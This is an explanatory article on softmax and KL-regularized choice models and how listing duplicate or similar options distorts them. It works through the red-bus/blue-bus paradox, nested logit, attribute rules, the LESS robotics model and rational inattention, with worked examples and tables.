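# How the way actions are counted and grouped changes softmax and KL-regularized choice

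## What are softmax choice and KL-regularized choice?

Softmax choice is a rule for turning the payoffs of options into probabilities of choosing them. Better options get larger probabilities, and no option gets a probability of zero. Economists call the rule the multinomial logit model. Psychologists call it the Luce choice rule, after R. Duncan Luce, who derived it in 1959 from a simple condition on choice. AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. KL-regularized choice is a more general rule that starts from default probabilities and shifts them toward options with higher payoffs, subject to a penalty for moving away from the defaults. Somebody has to list the options before either rule can be applied, and two lists for the same situation can lead to different behaviour.

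### Options, payoffs and the softmax formula

An option is something the chooser could do, under a label such as "take a taxi". A menu is a finite list of options. The payoff U(a) is a number that measures how good option a is for the chooser. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, the payoff is usually the total reward expected after taking the action. For every menu, a probabilistic choice rule gives each option a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. In *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) interpret each probability as how often the chooser would take that option if the same menu came up many times.

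Softmax is one such rule:

π(a) = exp(U(a)/λ) / Σ exp(U(b)/λ)

The sum runs over every option b on the menu, and π(a) is the probability of choosing a. The positive number λ is the temperature, which sets how strongly choice departs from always taking the best option. (Notation varies. Much of the literature writes β for 1/λ, while papers on language models tend to write β for λ itself, so the same letter can stand for opposite things.)

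Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a person crossing a city who can take a taxi, use public transport or walk. Suppose the payoffs are 2, 1 and 0. At λ = 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the person takes the taxi 67% of the time, uses public transport 24% of the time and walks 9% of the time. At λ = 4, dividing the payoffs by 4 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0 before exponentiation, and the shares are much closer together, at 42%, 33% and 25%. The taxi's share approaches 100% as λ falls towards zero, and all three shares approach a third as λ grows without limit.

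Payoffs affect the choice probabilities only through their differences relative to λ. Adding 10 to every payoff multiplies every exponential by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Doubling λ and every payoff also leaves them unchanged, so a temperature of 4 means little without a fixed payoff scale. Pitis (2026) concludes in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that choice data can never separate the temperature from the payoff scale.

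### KL divergence and the price of leaving a prior

The softmax formula does not account for habit. Someone who walks nearly everywhere and someone who has never walked to work get the same probabilities if their payoffs are the same. KL-regularized choice adds a prior over actions, p(a), which is the probability that the chooser would take option a before examining the payoffs. This prior describes the chooser's own tendencies and is distinct from prior beliefs, which concern what the payoffs are. A commuter may firmly believe that taxis are the fastest way to work and still, without thinking about it, set off on foot most mornings.

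Measuring how far a choice has moved from the prior takes a notion of distance between probability distributions, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(π‖p) = Σ π(a)·ln(π(a)/p(a))

KL(π‖p) is the average, weighted by the new probabilities π, of the logarithm of the factor by which each option's probability has changed. It is zero when π and p are the same and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives some probability to an option that has zero probability under p. Unlike an ordinary distance, it is not symmetric, so KL(π‖p) and KL(p‖π) generally differ. In the example, moving from a third each to the softmax shares gives a divergence of about 0.27 at λ = 1 and about 0.02 at λ = 4.

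A KL-regularized chooser picks the probabilities π that maximize

Σ π(a)·U(a) − λ·KL(π‖p)

which is the expected payoff minus a charge for leaving the prior. Here λ is a price, in units of payoff per unit of divergence. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the charge as the cost of thinking. On their account a decision transforms prior behaviour into final behaviour, and the transformation uses up time or energy or some other resource in proportion to the information it takes.

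The maximization has an exact solution:

π\*(a) = p(a)·exp(U(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(b)·exp(U(b)/λ)

The proof takes a few lines, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a compact version. Take logarithms in the definition of π\* and rearrange, which gives U(a) = λ·ln(π\*(a)/p(a)) + λ·ln Z. Put this expression for U(a) into the objective. The terms containing p cancel, and what remains is

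Σ π(a)·U(a) − λ·KL(π‖p) = λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π\*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second is never positive, because a KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the unique maximizer, and the proof needs no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives a family of related results from the same fact about KL divergence, and notes that control theorists, reinforcement-learning researchers and people who fine-tune language models each arrived at the exponential solution largely independently.

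The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a factor and then rescaled to sum to one. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) accordingly treats exp(U(a)/λ) as a "pseudo-likelihood". It is only "pseudo" because the factor is based on an option's payoff rather than on observed evidence about which option is "true".

Suppose the person crossing the city is a habitual walker, with a prior of 10% for the taxi, 30% for public transport and 60% for walking. The table compares this person's choice shares with those of the softmax chooser, rounded to whole percentages.

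| Option | Payoff | Softmax, λ = 1 | Softmax, λ = 4 | Walker's prior | Walker, λ = 1 | Walker, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 2 | 67% | 42% | 10% | 34% | 14% |
| Public transport | 1 | 24% | 33% | 30% | 38% | 33% |
| Walk | 0 | 9% | 25% | 60% | 28% | 52% |

The walker mostly rides at the lower λ, where the payoffs largely determine the choice, and mostly walks at the higher one. If λ kept growing, the shares would approach the prior. The highest attainable value of the objective is λ·ln Z, which Ortega and Braun call the certainty equivalent. A sure payoff of that size would be worth as much to the chooser as the whole menu. The certainty equivalent is close to the best payoff on the menu when λ is near zero, and falls toward the average payoff under the prior as λ grows.

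### Softmax as the case of equal prior weights

The softmax shares also drift back to something as λ grows, namely to a third each. This is no accident, and the link runs through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(π) = −Σ π(a)·ln π(a)

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and reaches its maximum, ln N, when N options are equally likely. Now let u be the uniform distribution over the N options, so that u(a) = 1/N. Then

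KL(π‖u) = Σ π(a)·ln(N·π(a)) = ln N − H(π)

so entropy equals ln N minus the divergence from the uniform distribution. Many reinforcement-learning methods maximize expected payoff plus λ times entropy, an "entropy bonus" that rewards the program for keeping its options open. By the identity just given, that objective equals expected payoff minus λ·KL(π‖u), plus the constant λ·ln N. While N stays fixed the constant makes no difference to which π is best, so the two objectives have the same solution. Setting p(a) = 1/N in the formula for π\* shows what it is, since the factor 1/N appears above and below the line and cancels, leaving softmax.

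A softmax chooser therefore has a prior that gives every label the same weight. Cundy and Filan describe such an agent as one that "starts out indifferent to its actions". This starting point is perhaps neutral for a given list, but it depends on how the list divides the actions. If the city has two taxi firms and the list names them separately, there are four labels, each with a prior weight of a quarter. The total prior weight on taking a taxi then rises from one third to one half, even though nothing about the city or the person has changed.

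### Partitions, refinements and duplicates

A person can cross a city in an enormous number of ways if every path and every change of pace counts as a different one. Cundy and Filan point out that people choose among a few familiar methods rather than among all these trajectories. A partition of the actions divides what an agent could do into labelled options, so that each possible course of action falls under exactly one label. "Taxi, public transport, walk" is a partition if those are the only ways across the city.

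A refinement is a finer partition, made by splitting one or more options into several. For example, splitting "public transport" into "bus" and "tram" refines the list above. In Ortega and Braun's mathematics, the options are the cells of a partition of a larger set, and each cell has a probability. Whether a KL penalty leads to the same behaviour under both lists depends on how the weight of "public transport" relates to the weights of "bus" and "tram".

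Duplicates are options with different labels that lead to the same consequences in every state of the world, such as hailing a taxi with the left hand and hailing it with the right. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay call two actions duplicates when there is zero probability that their payoffs differ. The chooser need not know what the common payoff is. Someone may not know whether taxis are quick today and still know that the choice of hand makes no difference.

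Two actions can have equal payoffs on one occasion without being exact duplicates. The bus and the tram may both take 25 minutes this morning, but a power cut would stop the tram and leave the bus running, so they are only similar. Most refinements that people would bother to make divide an action into similar actions like these. Exact duplicates are the limiting case, which is useful because intuition about them is firm.

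### Luce's condition

Luce derived softmax from a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA: the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu. If A and B are two menus that both contain options a and b, and π(a, A) is the probability of choosing a from A, then

π(a, A)/π(b, A) = π(a, B)/π(b, B)

whenever the ratios are well defined. Softmax satisfies this because the sum in the denominator is the same for both options and cancels, leaving a ratio of exp((U(a) − U(b))/λ). In the example at λ = 1, the person takes the taxi 2.72 times as often as public transport whether or not walking is possible. The argument does assume a fixed payoff function. If a new tram line empties the buses and makes them pleasanter, U itself has changed, and the old ratio need not survive.

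The converse also holds. By Luce's theorem, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state it, a choice rule has the form exp(α(a)) / Σ exp(α(b)) for some function α if it gives every option a positive probability in pairwise choices and obeys Luce's Choice Axiom. The axiom requires the probability of choosing a from a large menu to equal the probability that the option chosen from the large menu belongs to a smaller menu containing a, times the probability of choosing a from that smaller menu. This amounts to the constant-ratio condition.

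The theorem allows α(a) = U(a)/λ, which gives softmax, but also α(a) = U(a)/λ + ln p(a), which gives KL-regularized choice. So a chooser with an uneven prior also satisfies Luce's condition, as long as adding an option doesn't change the ratios between the existing options' prior weights. To get plain softmax, Pitis has to assume further that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on the difference in their payoffs, through the same function for every pair. With three or more options, the probability ratio of a to b times that of b to c must equal that of a to c, so the function must turn sums of differences into products. If better options must also get higher probabilities, only an exponential function does this.

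Positive probability for everything is a substantive assumption as well. Under softmax a terrible option keeps some share of the choices merely by being on the list, whereas a KL-regularized chooser never takes an option whose prior weight is zero. As for IIA, it makes no exception for an added option that duplicates an old one, which is the opening for the red-bus/blue-bus paradox that the economist Gerard Debreu raised in 1960. (Voting theory has a different condition of the same name, about how a group ranks candidates.)

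### Where people use these rules

Economists and psychologists fit softmax to human choices. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) note in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that every logistic regression on such data implicitly assumes softmax. In reinforcement learning, softmax is the standard way to keep a program exploring, often through an entropy bonus. Developers who fine-tune a language model commonly use the KL-regularized form, where the options are whole responses, U is a reward, and p is an earlier version of the model, called the reference model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the KL penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. However, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several works that got better results without the penalty.

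In each of these uses, the payoffs come from data, a reward function or a judgment about what matters, and someone estimates or tunes λ. Whoever writes down the problem chooses the list of options. A transport planner might list three ways of crossing the city where a taxi firm would list thirty, and the formulas work with either list.

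## How do models of human choice handle duplicate options?

Softmax handles duplicates badly, and economists have known this almost as long as they have known the rule. A year after Luce's book came out, Debreu published a three-page review of it in the *American Economic Review* and described a case in which Luce's condition seems to give the wrong answer. According to a footnote in Blavatskyy's *Debreu's choice model* (2024), the options were the Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under a different conductor. Later economists replaced the music with public transport, and the bus version became the usual example.

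### The red bus and the blue bus

A commuter takes the train half the time and a red bus the other half. The bus company then paints some of its buses blue without changing routes, fares or timetables, so the commuter now chooses among the train, a red bus and a blue bus. In *Behavioral Foundations of Nested Stochastic Choice and Nested Logit*, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2021) find it plausible that the commuter would still take the train half the time and each color of bus a quarter of the time.

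Luce's condition rules this out. The commuter used to take the train as often as the red bus, so those two must still have equal shares. The commuter would also split trips evenly between the train and the blue bus if those were the only options, so they must have equal shares too. Each option therefore gets a third of the trips, and the two buses together get two thirds. Bierlaire's *Nested logit*, a lecture for transport engineers, draws the practical consequence that a city where half the travellers drive would raise the share of public transport from 50% to 66% by painting its buses in two colours.

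Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, point out that no rule of Luce's kind can produce or even approximate the intuitive pattern, because the even splits between pairs force all three weights to be equal. Better estimates of the payoffs therefore would not help. The paper also gives a version with three colours of bus. Suppose the commuter picks any one bus over the train 60% of the time and doesn't care about colour. With all three buses and the train on offer, each bus might get 20% and the train 40%. The train would then be the most popular single option, even though it is chosen less often than any bus in a pairwise choice. Luce's rule, with weights of 3 for each bus and 2 for the train, would give the train 18%.

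### What an extra copy is worth

The size of the error follows directly from the softmax formula. Suppose a menu lists m duplicates of an option with payoff U. Each of them has weight exp(U/λ), so together they weigh

m·exp(U/λ) = exp((U + λ·ln m)/λ)

The right-hand side is the weight of a single option with payoff U + λ·ln m. Listing an option m times therefore has the same effect on the other options as listing it once and raising its payoff by λ·ln m. This bonus, the count effect, grows slowly but without limit as m increases. It is 0.69λ for two copies, 2.30λ for ten and 6.91λ for a thousand.

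In the example of the person crossing the city, listing two taxi firms separately raises the total share of taxis from 67% to 80% at λ = 1 and from 42% to 59% at λ = 4. This has the same effect as raising the payoff of a single taxi option by 0.69 at λ = 1 and by 2.77 at λ = 4. The second increase is larger than the gap of 2 between taking a taxi and walking. So duplicates matter most when the chooser responds weakly to payoffs. At very low temperatures this bonus is negligible next to any real difference in payoff, but the commuter's train and two buses are equally good, so each has a one-third share at every temperature.

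The same reasoning covers groups whose members differ. A group G contributes the sum of its members' weights, so the one payoff that could stand for the whole group without changing its total probability is

λ·ln Σ exp(U(b)/λ), summing over the options b in G

This is the group's certainty equivalent under softmax. If public transport consists of a bus with payoff 1 and a slower tram with payoff 0.5, the formula gives 1.47 at λ = 1, so adding the inferior tram makes public transport as a whole more attractive. Some of that increase may be justified, because on some mornings the tram is the better choice. But softmax also increases the group's value when the second option is a bus that differs only in colour, which adds no useful variety.

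### Independent errors

An older theory of choice explains where the bonus comes from. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that every option evokes a fluctuating impression and that people pick whichever impression happens to be strongest. In modern terms, the chooser takes the option with the largest value of U(a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a random error that stands for passing moods and for whatever the analyst has not measured. Economists call this random utility. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. If they are instead independent of each other and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, for which

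P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/λ))

then the choice shares are exactly the softmax shares at temperature λ. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, credits this result to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. He then proves that once people choose from three or more options, no other distribution of independent errors will do.

Now list one option m times. Someone picks one of the copies if the luckiest of them beats everything else on the menu. The largest of m independent errors lies below x only if all m of them do, and the probability of that is

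exp(−exp(−x/λ))^m = exp(−m·exp(−x/λ)) = exp(−exp(−(x − λ·ln m)/λ))

The highest of m independent Gumbel draws follows the original Gumbel distribution moved up by λ·ln m, the same bonus as before. Together, the copies are more likely to be chosen than one copy alone because they get m chances at a high draw.

Offering a bus in two colours should not make people more likely to take the bus. Bierlaire notes that the error terms stand for attributes such as fare, frequency, comfort and convenience, which the red and blue buses share. If both buses have the same error, the larger of the two errors equals each of them, so the second bus adds no advantage. Travellers then choose the bus half of the time, and if they pick the colour by coin toss, they take each colour a quarter of the time.

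The duplicates paradox arises with any common error distribution, not just the Gumbel, as long as the errors are independent. Three options with equal payoffs must then each be chosen a third of the time, by symmetry, so Thurstone's normal errors lead to the same paradox. The Gumbel distribution is special when every option is duplicated equally. Yellott compares a tray holding a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk with a tray holding k identical portions of each. The chance that someone takes coffee should presumably be the same for both trays. He proves that, among models with independent errors, only the Gumbel one guarantees this, because every drink gains the same λ·ln k and equal gains cancel. If errors could not exceed some maximum, a person facing a large enough tray would almost always take their favourite drink. Softmax choice probabilities therefore stay the same when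 every option is split into the same number of copies, but change when some options are split more finely than others.

Matějka and McKay complain that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why the errors should follow this distribution. Yellott's tray example is perhaps the closest to such a reason, but it applies only if the errors are independent.

### Nested logit

The standard repair in applied economics, nested logit, lets similar options share part of their error. The analyst sorts the options into groups called nests, with each option in exactly one nest. An option's error is then the sum of a part common to its nest and a part of its own. The resulting choice probabilities have two stages, as if the person chose a nest and then an option within it. With a temperature of λ between nests, a nest G has the weight

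W(G) = (Σ exp(U(b)/(τλ)))^τ, summing over the options b in G

and an option a in that nest has the probability

π(a) = [W(G) / Σ W(G′)] · [exp(U(a)/(τλ)) / Σ exp(U(b)/(τλ))]

where G′ runs over all the nests and b over the options in G. The number τ normally lies between 0 and 1. It says how far the options in a nest count as separate. In Bierlaire's derivation the correlation between the total errors of two options in the same nest is 1 − τ², so τ = 1 means unrelated errors and τ near 0 means nearly identical ones.

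The weight of a nest of m duplicates is m^τ·exp(U/λ), so the count effect shrinks from λ·ln m to τ·λ·ln m. At τ = 1 the model is plain softmax. As τ approaches 0, the nest's weight approaches that of a single option, and the commuter's shares approach a half for the train and a quarter for each bus. The table gives the buses' combined share when they compete with one equally good train.

| Colours of bus | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ near 0 |
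|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 59% | 52% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 97% | 67% | 50% |

The bottom row shows that an intermediate τ dampens the count effect without removing it, so a long enough list of copies will still outweigh the train. This hardly matters to a transport planner with five modes of travel, but it could matter a good deal where somebody can generate thousands of labels.

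Analysts estimate τ from data and often get intermediate values. Bierlaire's worked case has 2,544 observations of choices among a nonstop flight, a one-stop flight on a single airline and a one-stop flight that changes airlines. Putting the two one-stop flights in a nest gives a τ of about 0.53. At that value, two equally good one-stop flights weigh as much as 1.44 options, where plain logit would count 2. The nested model also fits clearly better than plain logit, with a test statistic of 35.4 against a critical value of 3.84 at the 5% level. Some studies have found values of τ above 1. Kovach and Tserenjigmid mention one on product bundling and read such values as a sign that the options in a nest complement each other.

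The modeller still has to decide which options belong in the same nest. This is easy for buses but can be harder for flats. Kovach and Tserenjigmid note that people may group flats by neighbourhood, and the modeller may not know where each person draws the boundaries. They show how to recover the nests from choices. Two options count as similar if the ratio of their probabilities is the same on every menu. The red and blue buses are similar because their ratio stays at 1:1 whether or not the train is available. The red bus and the train are not, because their ratio falls from 1:1 to 1:2 when the blue bus is added. Real data never satisfy such conditions exactly, so the procedure finds the grouping that comes closest. It needs choices from many overlapping menus, and it cannot assign an option to a nest if nobody has yet been offered it.

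Pitis calls this similarity effect the main way Luce's condition fails, and recommends nested logit when a set of actions contains many near-duplicates. He gives the same advice for reward models, which learn from human comparisons of a language model's answers.

### Choosing an attribute first

Separate nests cannot represent similarities that overlap. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer describe three airlines that serve two destinations. The first flies to both, the second only to one and the third only to the other. A traveller likes the destinations equally and doesn't care which airline they fly. The first airline shares a destination with each of the other two, but those two share none with each other, so no division into separate nests captures all the similarities.

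Their solution, the attribute rule, applies Luce's formula to the features that people care about. The chooser picks an attribute in proportion to its desirability and then picks an option that has it:

π(a) = Σ [w(x) / Σ w(y)] · [n(x,a) / Σ n(x,b)]

The outer sum runs over the attributes x of option a, while y runs over all attributes on the menu and b runs over the options. The weight w(x) is the desirability of attribute x, and n(x,a), usually 0 or 1, measures how strongly option a has that attribute. If no two options share an attribute, the second bracket equals one and the formula reduces to Luce's rule.

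In the example with three colours of bus, suppose "bus" has a desirability of 3 and "train" has a desirability of 2. The commuter chooses a bus with probability 3/5 however many colours there are, and then divides that probability among the colours. In the airline example, suppose both destinations have a desirability of 1. When all three airlines are available, the traveller chooses each destination with probability 1/2, then chooses with equal probability between the two airlines that serve it. The first airline gets 1/2 of the choices and the others get 1/4 each. If only the first and second airlines are available, the first gets all the trips to the destination that it alone serves and half of the trips to the other, or 3/4 in total. A Luce rule that matched those pairwise shares would give the first airline 3/5 of the choices when all three are available. In effect, the second and third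 airlines together are a duplicate of the first, although neither is a duplicate on its own.

Gul and colleagues define duplicates by behaviour. Two sets of options are duplicates for a given person if swapping one for the other never changes the probabilities of the remaining options. A commuter who loves red buses has no duplicates in Debreu's example, even if the buses are mechanically identical. The behavioural definition can therefore classify options differently from the definition by consequences. It suits economists who want to predict what people do, but it is less useful for judging whether a chooser *should* respond to a relabelling, because if the relabelling changes the person's choices, the definition counts the options as different.

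Given a rich enough supply of options and menus, the attribute rule is provably the only one that ignores duplicates and keeps Luce's independence for options with nothing in common. In such a setting, the choices also determine the attributes and their desirabilities, up to scale. The richness condition is demanding. It requires, among other things, that each attribute have several options with only that attribute, which Gul and colleagues describe as an idealization. Attribute rules can also approximate any random utility model, regardless of how its errors are correlated.

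Even a rule that ignores duplicates on a single menu can be sensitive to how a decision unfolds over time. In an example by the same economists, a person can take s, take t or wait, and can wait up to twice before having to choose. If s and t are equally desirable and both remain available throughout, each is chosen half the time. Under the attribute rule, removing s from the final stage raises its overall probability to about 54%. This is because having more chances to take s later makes the person more willing to put it off, and some of those who wait end up with t.

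### Dividing by density

The duplicates problem is harder in robotics. A robot that works beside people has to guess their goals from their movements, usually by assuming that they choose among possible paths by softmax. But paths have no natural labels. They form a continuum in which every path has countless near-copies and some regions are more crowded than others. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. Adding two more paths on the right, close to the existing one, lowers the predicted probability of going left from 50% to 25%.

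Their model, LESS (for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), starts from the attribute rule and treats a path's measurable features as its attribute. Paths with identical features would then count as one option. Since paths in a continuum rarely match exactly, the model softens this into a degree of similarity and divides each path's softmax weight by the amount of similar company it has:

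π(a) ∝ exp(U(a)/λ) / D(a), where D(a) = Σ s(a,b)

The sum runs over all sampled paths b, including a itself, and becomes an integral when the paths form a continuum. The similarity s(a,b) is greatest when a and b have the same features, and it decreases along a bell curve as their features move apart. The curve's width, called the bandwidth, determines how different two paths must be to count as separate. If we scale the similarity of identical paths to 1, m copies that resemble no other paths each have density D = m, so together they have the same total weight as one path.

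Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 80 participants recruited online, excluding 3 who failed an attention check. Each participant chose a route around an obstacle in the middle of a small grid. In the control condition there were two good routes, mirror images of each other, and 47.5% of participants went left. A separate group saw the same grid with two more good routes on the right, equal to the original in length, colour and number of turns, and 41% went left. Softmax, fitted to the control group's preferences, predicted 23%, while LESS predicted no change from 47.5%. The observed choices differed significantly from the softmax prediction (chi-square = 6.27, 37 participants, p < 0.05) but not from the LESS prediction (chi-square = 0.72, p = 0.4).

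This result is decent evidence against the full count effect but much weaker evidence for LESS. The 41% represents 15 of 37 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 57%. The point estimate corresponds to a nested logit with τ of about 0.26, but the interval covers everything from complete grouping to a τ well above 0.8. The LESS prediction also didn't depend on the model's similarity formula, because Bobu and colleagues assigned the left route a density of one and the right-hand routes a density of three. Any model that treats the right-hand routes as a single option, including the attribute rule, would also have predicted 47.5%. People also favoured one of the three right-hand routes over the others, which none of these models predicted.

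The choice model also affects what a robot learns from a person's movements. Softmax treats every close neighbour of a demonstrated path as a rival option, so a path with many neighbours has a low probability to begin with and the robot learns little from it. It learns too much from a path with few neighbours. Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from LESS choosers and as many from softmax choosers. In both cases, the inferences were better when the robot assumed the model that had generated the demonstrations. The case for LESS in robotics therefore depends on whether people choose that way, and the evidence that they do comes mainly from those 37 participants.

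They then had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, keeping it close to the table, for example, or away from a laptop. A computer cannot list every path the arm could take, so the researchers compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths, repeated this with ten different samples, and measured how much the conclusions varied. With one demonstration at a time and samples of up to 100 paths, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than softmax on the laptop task. With 300 or more paths, the difference disappeared. When the researchers pooled all 12 users' demonstrations, LESS gave less consistent conclusions than softmax. Their explanation is that a few of the pooled demonstrations are bound to fall in sparse regions, where softmax inference gives them so much influence that they determine the conclusion in every sample. Consistent conclusions can still be wrong,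 and Bobu and colleagues leave open which method was more accurate.

### Who decides what is similar?

All these repairs need information that the payoffs do not contain. Nested logit needs nests, the attribute rule needs attributes, and LESS needs a list of features, a way of measuring distance between them and a bandwidth. These choices affect which options the model treats as similar. If a robot's designer leaves out the feature that makes two routes feel alike to a person, the robot will count the routes separately. A large enough bandwidth would group the train with the buses.

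Blavatskyy's recent model agrees with Luce's on choices between two options but differs on larger menus. His formulas for three options imply that as the utilities of two of them converge, those two come to split the share that either would have alone against the third. This resolves the bus case without nests, but it treats options with equal payoffs as duplicates. An equally good tram and bicycle would therefore share a single option's weight against the taxi, even though they have little else in common. *The Luce model with replicas* (Faro, 2023) offers another recent alternative. Its main advantage is that it is more parsimonious than earlier repairs.

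When a list contains m exact copies of an option, the successful repairs in effect give each copy 1/m of the weight the option would have had alone, then apply the softmax formula. In KL-regularized choice, these weights are a prior over actions, and LESS amounts to using a prior proportional to 1/D(a). The prior has to change with the list. Adding the blue bus halves the red bus's weight but leaves the train's unchanged, and Luce's condition rules out this shift in relative weights. Economists and roboticists set such priors by hand or fit them to past choices. Matějka and McKay derive one from the chooser's knowledge that two payoffs must be the same.

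## Why does rational inattention ignore duplicate options?

In rational inattention, the prior over actions is the chooser's average behaviour. Giving an option a second label does not change that average, as long as the chooser knows that both labels mean the same thing. The economist Christopher Sims introduced the theory in 1998 to explain why economic variables respond slowly to events, and Matějka and McKay applied it to menus of separate options. In their model, people choose at random because they act on incomplete information, and they don't learn more because it isn't worth the attention it would take.

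### Paying to learn

The chooser knows which options are available but not their payoffs. Option a has payoff U(a,s) in state s of the world, and the chooser's prior probability of that state is g(s). Before choosing, they can look at a signal, which is anything whose probability depends on the state, such as a timetable or a friend's report. The model doesn't restrict what the signal can reveal, so a commuter could learn exactly how fast the red bus is and nothing about the blue one, or a little about both. The chooser then takes the option with the highest expected payoff given the signal.

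In rational inattention, the chooser's uncertainty is the entropy of their beliefs about the state. The average amount by which a signal reduces this entropy is called the mutual information between the signal and the state, and the model subtracts λ times this amount from the chooser's expected utility. Matějka and McKay motivate this measure with a person who learns by asking yes-or-no questions, with a penalty proportional to the expected number of questions. They acknowledge that their results depend crucially on the measure.

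No sensible chooser pays to distinguish two signals that lead to the same option. Each option therefore needs at most one signal, in effect "take the bus" or "take the train", and the whole strategy reduces to the probabilities π(a|s) of choosing a in state s. Averaged over the states, they give

p(a) = Σ g(s)·π(a|s)

and the chooser maximizes

Σ g(s)·[Σ π(a|s)·U(a,s) − λ·KL(π(·|s)‖p)]

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over options. The bracket is the objective of KL-regularized choice. The only novelty is that p no longer comes from outside, because it is the average of the very probabilities that the chooser is choosing.

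### The prior as average behaviour

To see what this does, suppose the chooser could measure the divergence from any prior q they liked. The average penalty would be

Σ g(s)·KL(π(·|s)‖q) = Σ g(s)·KL(π(·|s)‖p) + KL(p‖q)

The last term vanishes only when q equals p, so the chooser's own average is the cheapest prior available. Letting them pick q freely therefore changes nothing, and it makes the problem easier to solve. For a given q, the best behaviour in each state is the KL-regularized solution, which is worth λ·ln Z. It remains to find the q that maximizes

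Σ g(s)·λ·ln(Σ q(b)·exp(U(b,s)/λ))

The best q is p, and the choice probabilities are

π(a|s) = p(a)·exp(U(a,s)/λ) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ p(b)·exp(U(b,s)/λ)

This is Matějka and McKay's main theorem. The chooser doesn't know the payoffs, yet behaves like a KL-regularized chooser who does.

The maximization also determines p. Every option that the chooser ever takes must satisfy

Σ g(s)·exp(U(a,s)/λ) / Z(s) = 1

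Matějka and McKay call this the normalization condition, because multiplying both sides by p(a) gives the definition of p(a) as an average. For an option the chooser never takes, the sum can be less than 1 but not more. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) explains that if the sum for some option exceeded 1, the chooser would do better by taking that option more often. Unlike softmax, the theory therefore allows probabilities of exactly zero. An option that is worse than some other option in every state always gets zero.

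Plain softmax is the special case in which p gives every option the same weight, so the weights cancel. This happens when the options' payoffs can differ and the options are exchangeable, which means that swapping their labels would leave the chooser's beliefs unchanged. No other feature of the beliefs affects the formula. This derivation needs no Gumbel errors, and it shows that softmax is appropriate when the chooser cannot tell the options apart in advance. It does not cover a commuter who knows that two of the three options are the same bus in different colours, because those options are not exchangeable with the third.

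### Why a second colour adds nothing

If the red and blue buses have the same payoff in every state, their exponentials are equal, so the weights of the two buses appear only as a sum in the expression that q maximizes. The best weight for a single bus is therefore also the best total for two, and the train's probability in every state is the same as it was with one bus, which is Matějka and McKay's result on duplicates. The total can be split between the two colours in any proportion, including all to one of them. The proportion must be the same in every state, though, because letting the colour depend on the bus's speed would use information for no benefit.

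For example, suppose λ is 0.4, the train's payoff is always 1/2, and the bus's payoff is 1 if it is fast and 0 if it is slow, which are equally likely. By symmetry p is one half for each, so the commuter takes a fast bus with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.25)), or 77.7%, and a slow bus 22.3% of the time. Their average payoff is 0.64, or 0.57 after subtracting 0.07 for information. Never looking would give them 0.5. Finding out for certain takes one yes-or-no question, which would leave them with 0.47 after subtracting 0.28 for information. The table shows how often the commuter takes any bus as the number of colours grows.

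| Colours of bus | Softmax, fast | Softmax, slow | Rational inattention, fast | Rational inattention, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 22.3% | 77.7% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 87.5% | 36.4% | 77.7% | 22.3% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 74.1% | 77.7% | 22.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 77.7% | 22.3% |

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, the standard method for computing p, gradually removes softmax's error. It starts from any prior that gives every option some weight, works out the choice probabilities in each state, averages them over the states and uses the average as the next prior. If each label starts with a third, the two buses together start with 67%. The first round is plain softmax and lowers their average share to 62%. The next two rounds lower it to 58% and 56%, and it converges to 50%. Each colour ends up with a quarter, as Debreu's readers intuitively expect. The colours split evenly only because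 they started with equal weight, since each round multiplies both by the same factor.

### Options that are merely similar

Matějka and McKay also consider buses whose speeds are related but not identical. Each bus is fast half the time, the train is still worth 1/2, and ρ is the correlation between the buses' speeds. At ρ = 1 the buses are duplicates. At ρ = −1 exactly one of them is fast every morning, so a commuter who can identify the fast bus doesn't need the train. The table gives the buses' combined share of all trips. A fully informed commuter takes the train only when both buses are slow.

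| Correlation ρ | Rational inattention, λ = 0.4 | Full information | Softmax, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 61.9% |
| 0.9 | 52.6% | 52.5% | 62.8% |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
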